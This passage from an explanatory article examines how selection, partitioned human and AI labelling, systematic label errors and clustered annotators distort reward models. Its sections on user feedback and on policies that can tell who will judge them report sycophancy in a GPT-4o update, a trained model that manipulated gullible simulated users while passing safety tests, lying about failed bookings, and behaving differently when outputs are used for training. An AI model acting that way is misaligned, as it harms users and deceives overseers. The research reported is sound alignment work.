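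They explain this as two biases that partly cancel out. A neural network can fit its training examples very closely, which makes its errors on them smaller than its errors on new data. Active selection picks unusually difficult examples, which makes the training errors larger. Correcting only for the selection leaves the bias from overfitting in place. A straight line can't fit every point, so it overfits little and its position depends largely on the mix of examples.

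The result may not carry over to reward models with billions of parameters, because the networks in the main tests had only about 80,000 and the images were mostly handwritten digits. But there are other reasons to expect uncorrected selection to work well in training. A large model can learn about hard outputs and still treat routine ones differently, and it may already handle the routine ones well. Correcting for selection with large weights also magnifies labelling mistakes. In the example, one mislabelled routine output would count as much as 20 hard ones.

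Correcting for selection is most likely to help when the model is simple, when there is little overfitting, or when the selected data are very unbalanced. It also matters more when the model's scores have to be right on average, such as when the developer uses them to decide which outputs to release. The developer can train one model with weights and one without, then compare them on a random test set. Farquhar and colleagues recommend correcting for selection in the test itself, because overfitting is no longer a factor there.

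### When users decide whether to give feedback

Weighting is much harder when the people giving feedback choose what to rate. Suppose 10,000 users receive a flattering answer and half of them like it. If 5 percent of those who like it click thumbs-up and 1 percent of the others click thumbs-down, there are 250 positive ratings and 50 negative ones, so 83 percent of the ratings are positive. The developer can't work out the weights from the clicks alone, because a user's probability of clicking depends on the opinion the developer is trying to measure.

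OpenAI used ratings of this kind in an April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI's fuller account, *expanding on sycophancy*, says that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed memory and how recent the data were. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company also says, in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. According to *The User Is Always…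 a Genius!*, some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users in trials had rated it well.

This is good evidence that ratings from users can contribute to a harmful change in a model, and that a trial that relies on similar ratings may not catch it. It is much weaker evidence about selection, because OpenAI's explanation does not compare the users who clicked with those who didn't, or separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. If most users enjoy flattery when they read it, ratings from every user would have rewarded it too, and weighting the ratings differently would not have helped. The problem would then be that a quick reaction is a poor measure of whether an answer was useful.

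A developer could separate these explanations by asking a random sample of users to rate an answer, whether or not they would normally click, and to rate it again some weeks later. If most of the sample replies, a gap between their first ratings and the ordinary clicks would point to selection. A change between the first and second ratings would suggest that immediate reactions are misleading.

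## When human and AI labels cover different parts of the data

Feedback is partitioned when people label only the outputs the AI is unsure about and the AI labels the rest, as in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking procedure. The combined labels may be more accurate than those from either source alone, but it may still be unclear whose judgment a reward model trained on them has learned.

### One pattern with two explanations

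Suppose the AI labels routine prompts and people label hard ones. The AI chooses the longer response in 60 percent of its pairs, and people choose it in 40 percent of theirs. Perhaps people and the AI agree, and longer responses are better on routine prompts and worse on hard ones. Or perhaps people prefer the shorter response on both kinds of prompt, and the AI is biased towards length. These explanations imply opposite things about what people want on routine prompts, which make up most of the data. But they predict the same labels, so collecting more labels in the same way can't show which is right. Recording who labelled each pair doesn't help either, because the source and the kind of prompt always change together.

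Statisticians call this confounding. The usual way to rule it out is to ensure overlap, meaning that each source has some chance of labelling every kind of input. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) set out this condition for reward models and contrast it with how developers usually collect preference data.

When humans and an AI label different kinds of prompt, with no overlap, what a reward model learns depends on whether it can distinguish the two kinds. If it can, it may learn a separate standard for each. The labels don't contradict each other, because no prompt has a label from both sources, and the data don't show how the reward model will score a new prompt that resembles both kinds.

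If the reward model can't distinguish the cases where each standard applies, it blends the standards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, so the more common source of labels has more influence. Suppose people prefer a cautious answer to a confident one 90 percent of the time, and the AI prefers it 40 percent of the time. With 15 percent human labels and 85 percent AI labels, the cautious answer wins 0.15 × 90 + 0.85 × 40 = 47.5 percent of comparisons, and the reward model ranks the confident answer first. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues) shows that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when preferences come from a mixture of groups.

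### Why a consistent error does more harm

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs to label. The AI labels 8,500 and gets 8 percent wrong, or 680. People label the other 1,500, which are harder, and get 25 percent wrong, or 375. In total, 1,055 labels are wrong, or about 10.6 percent. The AI made most of these errors, but the developer might worry more about the human labels because people's error rate is about three times the AI's.

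But people's errors in this example are random, while the AI's all come from preferring responses that cite an invented source. If 4 percent of the policy's responses do this, about 8 percent of pairs contain exactly one such response (2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.077). The AI chooses the response with the invented source in all of these pairs and makes no other errors.

Random human errors mostly average out over many similar pairs, as long as people are right more than half the time. But on routine pairs where one response has an invented source, that response wins every time, so the reward model learns to score responses with invented sources higher.

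Training a policy against this reward model makes the error more common. In a simple form of this training, the policy writes n responses to each prompt and only the highest-scoring one is kept. If responses with an invented source always score higher than those without one, the share of kept responses that contain an invented source is 1 − 0.96ⁿ.

| Responses per prompt | Kept responses with an invented source |
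|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 16 | 48% |
| 64 | 93% |

An error in fewer than 7 percent of all labels can therefore end up in most of the policy's routine outputs. If an invented source adds only a little to the score, the error still becomes more common, but more slowly. Random errors make the choice among responses less reliable, but the kept response will still be better than average.

Research on automatic graders, which mark answers right or wrong, also distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random errors multiply the training signal by one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. If both rates are 25 percent, the signal is half as strong but still favours correct answers. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors, but not random ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under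 Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the error rates to correct for random errors, but these corrections would not remove a preference for invented sources. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that training reinforces even a systematic error only if the policy can produce the answer that the wrong label rewards.

Experiments support the claim that reward models tolerate random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with 8 billion parameters did about as well on benchmarks when 25 percent of its training labels were random. It was also stable under one kind of systematic shift, so a consistent error doesn't always damage a reward model's overall accuracy. But benchmarks may contain few examples of any one flaw, and they don't measure what happens when a policy exploits it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference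 Data* (2026) argues that reward models are likely to absorb consistent biases and that larger datasets don't reliably prevent this, though some of its evidence comes from other kinds of machine learning.

The clearest evidence of the damage during policy training comes from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on about 52,000 preferences per task. For a robot that feeds a patient, the reward model was right on 97.6 percent of test comparisons, but a policy trained against it succeeded only 60 percent of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time. In most of the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour movement in that direction but not where the spoon should stop, so the policy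 moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The test comparisons hardly covered that region, so the test accuracy did not reveal the error.

### Reward models trained on two standards

Two studies have tested partitioned labels fairly directly, though neither mixed human and AI labels. Both used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which people judged responses by helpfulness on one set of prompts and by harmlessness on another. They therefore show what can happen when the labelling standard depends on the kind of prompt, but not how large the effect would be if people labelled some prompts and a particular AI labelled the rest.

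Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the data with synthetic labels for the missing judgments, such as the helpfulness of each response to a harmful prompt. They varied how often the standard matched the prompt's original set, from 50 percent, where the two were unrelated, to 100 percent, where the partition was complete. They also told the reward models which standard to apply. With a complete partition, the models did well on new pairs of the kinds seen in training. When the researchers swapped the standards, accuracy fell to just below 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

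Accuracy on the swapped cases improved as overlap increased. It also improved when the model had a separate output for each standard, and further when training discouraged the model from using internal features that revealed the standard. But neither change to the model made up for having no overlap.

A second experiment suggests that weak overlap also causes problems. The researchers trained reward models on data in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on data where the correlation was negative. Accuracy fell from 64.5 percent with no correlation in training to 57.8 percent with a correlation of 0.9. On test data that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent, so a developer who ran only this usual test would hardly notice the problem.

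Siththaranjan and colleagues trained the reward model without information about which standard the human labellers had used. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to give a harmful answer. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on these prompts.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
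| Harmlessness only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |

People had labelled plenty of pairs for harmlessness, yet the combined model still preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of cases. This problem barely showed in its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

The researchers also propose a warning sign. They train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, and calculate:

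r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within the ranges)

A low r² suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's standard, affects the labels. In one version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. But a high r² would not rule out a partition. If the source of a label can be predicted perfectly from the prompt, the labels are consistent for each kind of prompt and the ranges may stay narrow. The ranges can also make training more cautious. In another version, scoring each response by the low end of its range reduced the share of cases in which the model preferred the harmful answer from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

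### Does learning carry over between kinds of input?

Dividing the labelling between humans and AI by kind of input would do less harm if what a reward model learned from one kind also applied to the others. The evidence on this comes from related cases, in which the source of the labels did not depend on the kind of input.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, had small models label preference data and trained larger reward models on those labels. They tested the larger models on the same dataset and on others with the same broad aim, helpfulness or harmlessness. With the simplest training method, accuracy was on average 1.0 point below what correct labels would have achieved on the same dataset, and 6.4 points below on other datasets. About 1.2 of those 6.4 points were due to the small models' labels, and the rest remained even when the larger models were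 trained on correct labels from the first dataset.

This suggests that better labels on hard outputs may do little to improve the scoring of routine ones, and vice versa. A training penalty that kept the model's internal representations close to their original state reduced the gap to 5.5 points. Even with this penalty, one large model was less accurate on a new dataset than the small model that had labelled its training data. The datasets differed in prompts, response styles and labelling procedures, so the study can't show which difference mattered most.

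More hopeful research trains models on easy items, where labels are reliable, and uses them on hard ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), a model given third-grade problems as examples did almost as well on college problems as a model given college problems. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trained reward models on the easier levels of a mathematics dataset and used them to guide a policy on harder problems. If this worked in general, developers could avoid collecting unreliable human labels on hard items.

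Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured difficulty by how thousands of models had answered the questions. Training on only easy or only hard data did not give consistent improvements across the full range of difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small graph problems helped with larger ones under every method except plain imitation of example answers, but accuracy still fell as problems became more complex. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared grade-school mathematics with very hard problems as training data for models that learn from a stronger model's feedback. The results differed by less than two points, but a varied mix of problems generally did better than either.

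This is a good reason to include a range of difficulties in the training data. It is weaker evidence about preference labels divided between people and an AI, because the correctness of a mathematical answer doesn't depend on who checks it. If people and the AI disagree about how cautious an answer should be, a model that generalises well may apply the AI's view more widely.

### Where reward models resist human labels

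In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied an open reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. In 26 percent of pairs, the trained model still gave the higher score to the response people had rejected. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which response was more helpful or harmless. When it picked one, its choice matched people's on 86 percent of the pairs where the reward model had scored people's preferred response higher both before and after training. The match was only 34 percent on pairs where the reward model had scored the rejected response higher both times.

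One explanation is that the two models had learned similar preferences from similar text, and the human labels were not enough to change those of the reward model. If so, partitioned feedback could make the problem worse, because AI labels on most of the data would reinforce those preferences and the few human labels would look like noise. But the human labels may often have been wrong. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference on 73 percent of pairs, and when the researchers read pairs themselves, they often couldn't tell the responses apart. The study didn't test partitioned feedback, because people labelled the whole dataset, so any conclusion about it is an inference.

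### When the policy can tell who will judge

A policy can also learn to behave differently with different judges. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, 2 percent of users gave good ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while still giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained model showed no difference from the original.

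The obvious remedies had limited success. Adding standard safety data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data. Using an AI judge to filter out harmful conversations often helped more, but it could lead to subtler problems. In a booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about them. Partitioned feedback may weaken this protection, since a prompt's difficulty is a clue to whether a person or an AI will judge the response. In the earlier example, the policy could learn to cite invented sources on routine prompts and avoid them on hard ones, and human raters would never see the flaw. This outcome is plausible, but the experiment used simulated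 users and did not compare human raters with AI raters.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces raters' preference for agreeable answers from the comparison data to the reward model and then to the policy, where it grows stronger, and proposes a change to training that stops the increase. Models can also behave differently when they infer that their answers are used for training. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) warn in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that such strategic behaviour can create a false sense of safety.

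### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to see where human and AI labels differ is to have both sources label some of the same items. In the example with 10,000 pairs, AI labels on the 1,500 hard pairs would cost very little. Having people label a random 5 percent of the routine pairs would add 425 labels, or about 14 hours of work at two minutes each. In about 34 of these pairs, one response would contain an invented source. If people are right on 90 percent of routine pairs, they would reject that response about 31 times, while the AI would choose it every time.

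People would also disagree with the AI on about 39 other pairs because of their own mistakes. The developer would have to read about 70 disagreements to find the pattern, which is manageable. Like other random checks, this one could miss rare flaws, and the developer would need to weight the labels if also training on them.

The developer should compare the two sources item by item, because similar overall accuracy can hide large differences. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared majority-style votes of three people with answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 3,957 items from eight datasets. People were right on 62.5 percent of items and the AI on 65.3 percent. But on 12.7 percent of items only the people were right, and on 15.5 percent only the AI was. People did relatively well at spotting deception by AI systems, and the AI did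 relatively well on questions of bias and fairness. Even with such differences, dividing the work is not easy. Across 260 set-ups, the best rule for choosing between human and AI answers averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

People should label the shared items without AI help. In the same study, unaided people were right on 36.7 percent of the items that Sonnet got wrong, while those who saw three suggested answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6 percent. The researchers caution that other differences between the groups may have contributed. Still, labels from assisted raters would probably make people and the AI look more alike than they are.

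Another remedy is to assign items near the confidence threshold to people or the AI at random. If the threshold is 0.62, the developer could toss a coin to decide who labels each item with a confidence between 0.57 and 0.67. Within that range, who labels an item no longer depends on the kind of input, so a clear difference between the two sets of labels must come from the raters. This lowers accuracy only slightly if the developer chose the threshold well, because people and the AI should be about equally accurate there. With 500 items for each source, a difference of 10 percentage points in how often people and the AI choose the longer response would be clear, but a difference of 3 points would not.

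This method covers only items on which the AI is fairly unsure. It would miss an AI's preference for invented sources if the AI's confidence on those items were well above the threshold. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe random allocation across the whole range as the gold standard, but that gives up most of the benefit of sending each item to the better rater. Having humans label a small random sample of all the AI-labelled items seems the best use of a limited budget.

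Developers can also remove cues that reveal whether a label came from a person or an AI. Both should judge responses from the same policies, in the same format, and the training data should not include notes that only one of them writes. If people mostly judge one model's responses and the AI mostly judges another's, a reward model could learn to associate each model's style with the standard used to judge it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that five strong reward models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and the styles of particular models.

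Hiding cues can make a reward model less accurate, because the kind of prompt can be a good reason to apply a different standard. A summary should usually be more concise than a short story, and a reward model that can't use the type of task will judge one of them badly. Hiding cues also can't remove information about the prompt's difficulty, which both the reward model and the policy need. Removing cues is therefore useful alongside overlap but does not adequately replace it.

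### Specialists who only rule out answers

Yin and colleagues use a partition on purpose. Some questions need knowledge from several fields, and no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still say that it isn't a heart disease. For multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different field, the procedure is:

1. Choose one of the specialists at random for each question.
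2. Ask only whether the answer is the option in that specialist's field.
3. If the specialist says yes, record the correct answer. If not, record that option as ruled out.
4. Count how often the AI's answer differs from the ruled-out option.

Let K be the number of options and q the share of ruled-out labels that the AI's answer avoids. The estimate of the AI's accuracy is:

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

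Suppose there are four options and 300 ruled-out labels, and the AI avoids the ruled-out option 280 times. Then q is 0.933, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.80. The formula works because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones. An AI that is wrong on 20 percent of questions will choose the ruled-out option on a third of those, or 6.7 percent of all questions, which is 20 out of 300.

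Each ruled-out label carries less information than a correct answer. To reach the same precision, the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many ruled-out labels as correct answers. That is 3.5 times as many in this example, so 1,050 ruled-out labels would replace 300 correct answers. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20 percent, the developer would need 71 times as many. The method therefore suits questions with few options and an AI that is already fairly good, and it works better combined with some correct answers.

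On a set of medical abstracts, the estimated accuracy was 70.4 percent using correct answers, 68.8 percent using ruled-out labels and 69.7 percent using both. Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out labels to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. In these tests, the researchers generated the labels from known answers rather than collecting them from specialists, so the results don't show how often specialists would be unsure, make mistakes or disagree about where their fields end.

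The first step chooses the specialist at random, so the choice doesn't depend on the question. This prevents the confusion that ordinary partitioned feedback creates. A developer might instead save time by sending each question to the specialist who seemed most relevant, but then the ruled-out option would often be the most tempting wrong answer. If the AI chose that option in half of its errors instead of a third, q would be 0.90 and the formula would give an accuracy of 70 percent, when the true figure is 80 percent.

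## When labels come in clusters

Preference labels are rarely independent. An annotator who likes long answers brings that preference to every pair she rates. If ten comparisons share a prompt, one ambiguous phrase can affect all ten. And if most feedback comes from one group of users, the others barely influence the result.

### What clustered labels are worth

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which Kish proposed in 1965 for surveys. It is the variance of an estimate from clustered data, divided by the variance it would have with equally many independent observations. For clusters of equal size:

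design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of labels per cluster, and r is the correlation within a cluster, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Suppose 100 annotators supply 100 labels each and r is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 1,680 independent ones. If annotators chose the longer response in 60 percent of pairs, the margin of error would be 2.3 points, compared with 1 point if the labels were independent.

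More labels from the same people help very little. If each annotator labels another 100 pairs, the 20,000 labels are worth about 1,830 independent labels, and however many pairs these 100 people label, the total can never be worth more than 100 / 0.05 = 2,000. If 100 new annotators supply the extra labels instead, the total is worth about 3,360.

When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using the average size for m. That is too optimistic if a few people supply most of the labels. A better choice is the sum of the squared cluster sizes, divided by the total number of labels. If one annotator supplied 2,400 of the 10,000 labels and the other 99 supplied about 77 each, the average would still be 100, but the sum of squares method would give 634, and the labels would be worth only about 306 independent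 labels.

The value of r depends on what the developer wants to estimate, so a dataset has no single r. If the two responses appear in random order, nearly everyone will choose the first one about half the time, so r for that choice is close to zero. But r may be much larger for how often people choose the longer or more cautious response.

Clustering matters most when two models are nearly tied. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of independent judgments needed for a 90 percent chance of detecting a preference as 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the win rate from one half. If one model wins 56 percent of comparisons, detecting the preference takes about 731 independent judgments. With r at 0.05, that rises to 4,350 if each annotator makes 100 judgments, but to 1,425 if each makes 20.

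### Measured correlations

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, nobody has directly measured r among RLHF annotators. The paper gives an example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200 who share working conditions. If r were 0.1, they would give about as much information as 48 independent raters. Shared conditions can also cause bias. If stress shifted people's choices by 15 points in a fifth of the labels, the average would shift by 3 points whatever r was, and hiring more people under the same conditions would not correct it.

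Measurements from related work suggest that r can be large. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four AI models answered 120 prompts five times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so for comparing kinds of prompt, the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. However, giving every model the same prompts was an advantage for comparing the models.

Repeated ratings by a single AI model add even less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 among such ratings, so ten ratings of an item are equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A developer can sample an AI rater fifty times to gauge its confidence, but should not count the samples as fifty independent ratings.

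In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate how well emojis from eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Leaving aside differences between the models, 29 percent of the variance in ratings came from who was rating. This was partly because one annotator was more generous, averaging 4.35 out of 5 while the others averaged 2.86 and 3.31. Generosity would cancel out in a preference label, because it raises the ratings of both responses. But the annotators also disagreed about which models were better, which would still affect preference labels.

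In the usual analysis, which treats the three annotators as the only ones of interest, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated them as a sample of possible annotators, no difference was significant. Leaving out one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first or last depending on which annotator was left out. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators, and that with three, no number of sentences would be enough. Their estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three people, and people may well agree more about ordinary answers than about emojis.

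### Learning the annotator instead of the task

A model can also learn annotators' habits. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets whose annotators had written the examples. Including the writer's identity in the model's input raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points, and the model could often identify the most prolific writers from the text alone. In the smallest dataset, one of the 84 annotators had written 24 percent of the examples, and accuracy on examples by annotators absent from the training data was up to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. In the largest dataset, with 400,000 examples, the drop was at most about 5 points.

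These models are old, and people who only choose between two responses give fewer clues to who they are than people who write whole questions. The risk is probably greatest when annotators also write the prompts they rate, because the prompt can then reveal whose preferences the label will reflect.

A developer who knows who made each label can estimate each person's reliability and weight the labels accordingly. *RE-PO* (2025) did this for the 227 annotators in the training data of MultiPref, the dataset behind HyPER. On a standard benchmark, a Llama model's win rate rose from 39.3 to 44.4 percent, and a Mistral model's from 26.4 to 28.8. But such a method may mistake people with unusual but settled views for careless ones, since both disagree with the majority.

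Adding annotators can make a reward model worse if they want different things. *PrefMoE* (2026) kept the number of labels fixed in simulated control tasks and varied the number of annotators. Models that learned a single standard did worse as the pool grew to 100, while the performance of a model that could route labels to different sub-models stayed steady. These tasks had a known goal, so differences in taste could only make it harder to learn. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the advice to spread labels across more people. A chat model would also learn more easily from ten like-minded annotators, but they would be a poor guide to what its users want.

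Differences between annotators' preferences may also undermine targeted selection. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), no selection method beat random choice on crowdsourced labels, and the paper attributes this to such differences.

### Test sets that share prompts or people

Suppose each prompt has five comparisons, and the developer sets aside a random 10 percent of all comparisons for testing. For any comparison in the test set, the chance that the other four from the same prompt are also in the test set is about 1 in 10,000 (0.1⁴). Nearly every test prompt therefore also appears in training, and the reward model can score well by memorizing which answers to those prompts were good.

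Sadab and Sakhawat measured this kind of leakage in their own data, where each sentence appeared once for every AI model. Splitting the data row by row, instead of keeping each sentence's rows together, raised the classification score by 3.1 points and changed which model ranked first.

The developer can fix this by keeping all the labels from a cluster together, in either the training set or the test set. Geva and colleagues recommend this for annotators, and it applies to prompts and conversations too. Doing it for people and prompts at once wastes many labels. If the developer holds out 10 percent of each and everyone labels a random mix of prompts, only 1 percent of the labels pair a new person with a new prompt, and another 18 percent can't go in either set because only the person or only the prompt is new. Separate tests on new prompts and on new people waste fewer labels and show which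 of the two the model handles badly.

### When groups want different things

Annotators often disagree for reasons other than error. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had three people relabel 160 pairs from HH-RLHF and explain their choices. Among the cases where the annotators disagreed most, the researchers attributed 37 percent to different thresholds, 29 percent to different criteria, 28 percent to highly subjective questions and 2 percent to mistakes. The annotators had no strict definition of "helpful" or "harmless", so clearer instructions might have removed some of the disagreement.

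A reward model trained on everyone's labels must learn a single standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the annotator's identity as hidden context, which influences the label but is missing from the model's input. The resulting standard may be no annotator's first choice. Suppose half the annotators want technical answers and half want plain ones, and every pair of the four responses below is compared equally often.

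| Response | First half's ranking | Second half's ranking | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| Plain | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Mixture | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Mixture with typing errors | 3 | 3 | 33% |

Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by average win rate, so the mixture ranks first. The mixture may be a sensible compromise or a poor answer for everyone, depending on how strongly each half feels, which the labels do not record.

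Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, using invented numbers, that including the information makes the answer 1 point worse for each of the 80 percent who are well off and 20 points better for each of the others. The average gain is 3.2 points, yet 80 percent of the labels favour leaving the information out. The researchers proved that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving extra weight to strong feelings could give control to an extreme minority.

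Developers can at least keep the individual votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on the share of annotators who chose each response, instead of only the majority choice. If the developer knows which group a user belongs to, the model can also take the group as input and learn a separate standard for each one.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

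Some labels may not reflect a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They also split the annotators of PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. According to the paper, with five annotators voting on each prompt, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

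If so, removing inconsistent annotators makes the standard stricter, and their inconsistency is more than noise that averages out. But the size of the effect is uncertain. An appendix reports 17 changed verdicts when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. The headline figure of 18.6 percent matches the 17 alone if there were about 91 prompts, or the two counts added together if there were about 150. In the second case, removing inconsistent annotators would have changed only about 11 percent of verdicts. Even a randomly chosen half would change some verdicts, because votes among five people vary by chance.

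The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, so someone who carefully distinguished mild privacy risks from serious ones could look inconsistent. Repeated ratings of the same item are better evidence. Developers will need them because age, education and politics did little to predict who was inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

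### Choosing whom to ask

To decide whose labels to collect from people and whose to leave to AI, the rule that Ding and colleagues proposed in October 2026 gives each person a score U between 0 and 1 for how accurately the training labels represent their preferences. The value of one more question to that person is roughly:

value = expected error removed × priority weight × (U + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The method estimates the expected error by comparing the AI's prediction with those of three other models. It then asks the question with the highest value, updates U and repeats. If ρ is 1, the last factor disappears and only the weighted average matters. If ρ is −5, the same correction counts about 1.6 times as much for someone whose U is 0.77 as for someone whose U is 0.87.

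When ρ was 1, doubling the priority weight of a designated tenth of the people raised their average U by 9 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, but it also used more than a third of the budget and left the worst-represented people worse off. Lowering ρ to −5 reduced that harm but cut the designated group's gain to about 4 points.

These choices hardly affected the trained policy, at least with the synthetic preferences tested. On the two datasets where the researchers compared four settings, each measure of how well the policy predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 points. Ding and colleagues' rule beat random choice by at least 0.37 points on the same measures. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from finding the AI's errors, and there is little sign so far that priority in labelling is reflected in the finished model.

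### Which responses to compare

Some dependence between labels is useful. If people compare A with B and B with C, a reward model can infer how A compares with C. If they compare only A with B and C with D, the model has to estimate how A compares with C from the similarity of the texts.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) calculates this benefit for K responses when people label every pair equally often. A reward model can score each response using its K − 1 comparisons with the others, while an unrestricted preference model learns each pair separately. The upper bound on the largest error is about √K times as high for the preference model, or about four times as high with 16 responses. The reward model has this advantage only if one score per response can represent people's preferences, which may not be possible when groups disagree.

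Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, had a model write responses that branched like a tree, so that many shared an opening and differed only later. Using about 20,000 comparisons per task, they trained one reward model on these responses and another on independently written ones. Policies trained with the first reward model beat those trained with the second 65 percent of the time, on average, across chat, school mathematics and dialogue summaries. A likely reason is that responses with a shared opening differ in fewer ways, so each label shows more precisely what made one better than the other.

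Their theory predicts this advantage only for diverse tasks with few labels. If labels are plentiful, independent responses should do better on diverse tasks, and on simpler tasks the two kinds of response should do about equally well. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results, so it is unclear whether people could reliably tell such similar responses apart. Labellers would read about a fifth less text on average, since they could skip the shared opening.

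### Collecting and analysing clustered labels

A developer can limit most of these problems while collecting the labels:

1. Record a pseudonym for the annotator with every label, along with the prompt, the conversation, the time and, if people consent, the user group.
2. Cap the number of labels per person. With r at 0.05, 10,000 labels are worth 1,680 independent ones at 100 per person and about 5,130 at 20 per person.
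3. Assign annotators to kinds of input at random. If one person labels all the medical prompts, that person's habits will look like a feature of medical prompts, just as an AI's do in partitioned feedback.
4. Have several people label some of the same pairs, and have each person label some pairs twice.
5. Split the data by prompt or by annotator before training.
6. Calculate margins of error from clusters instead of single labels.

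The cap involves a trade-off, because practised raters are more accurate and every new one needs training. It also makes it harder to measure each rater's consistency using repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items in between. For someone who labels only 100 pairs, that is 15 to 20 percent of the work, so the developer may only be able to estimate consistency across the whole pool.

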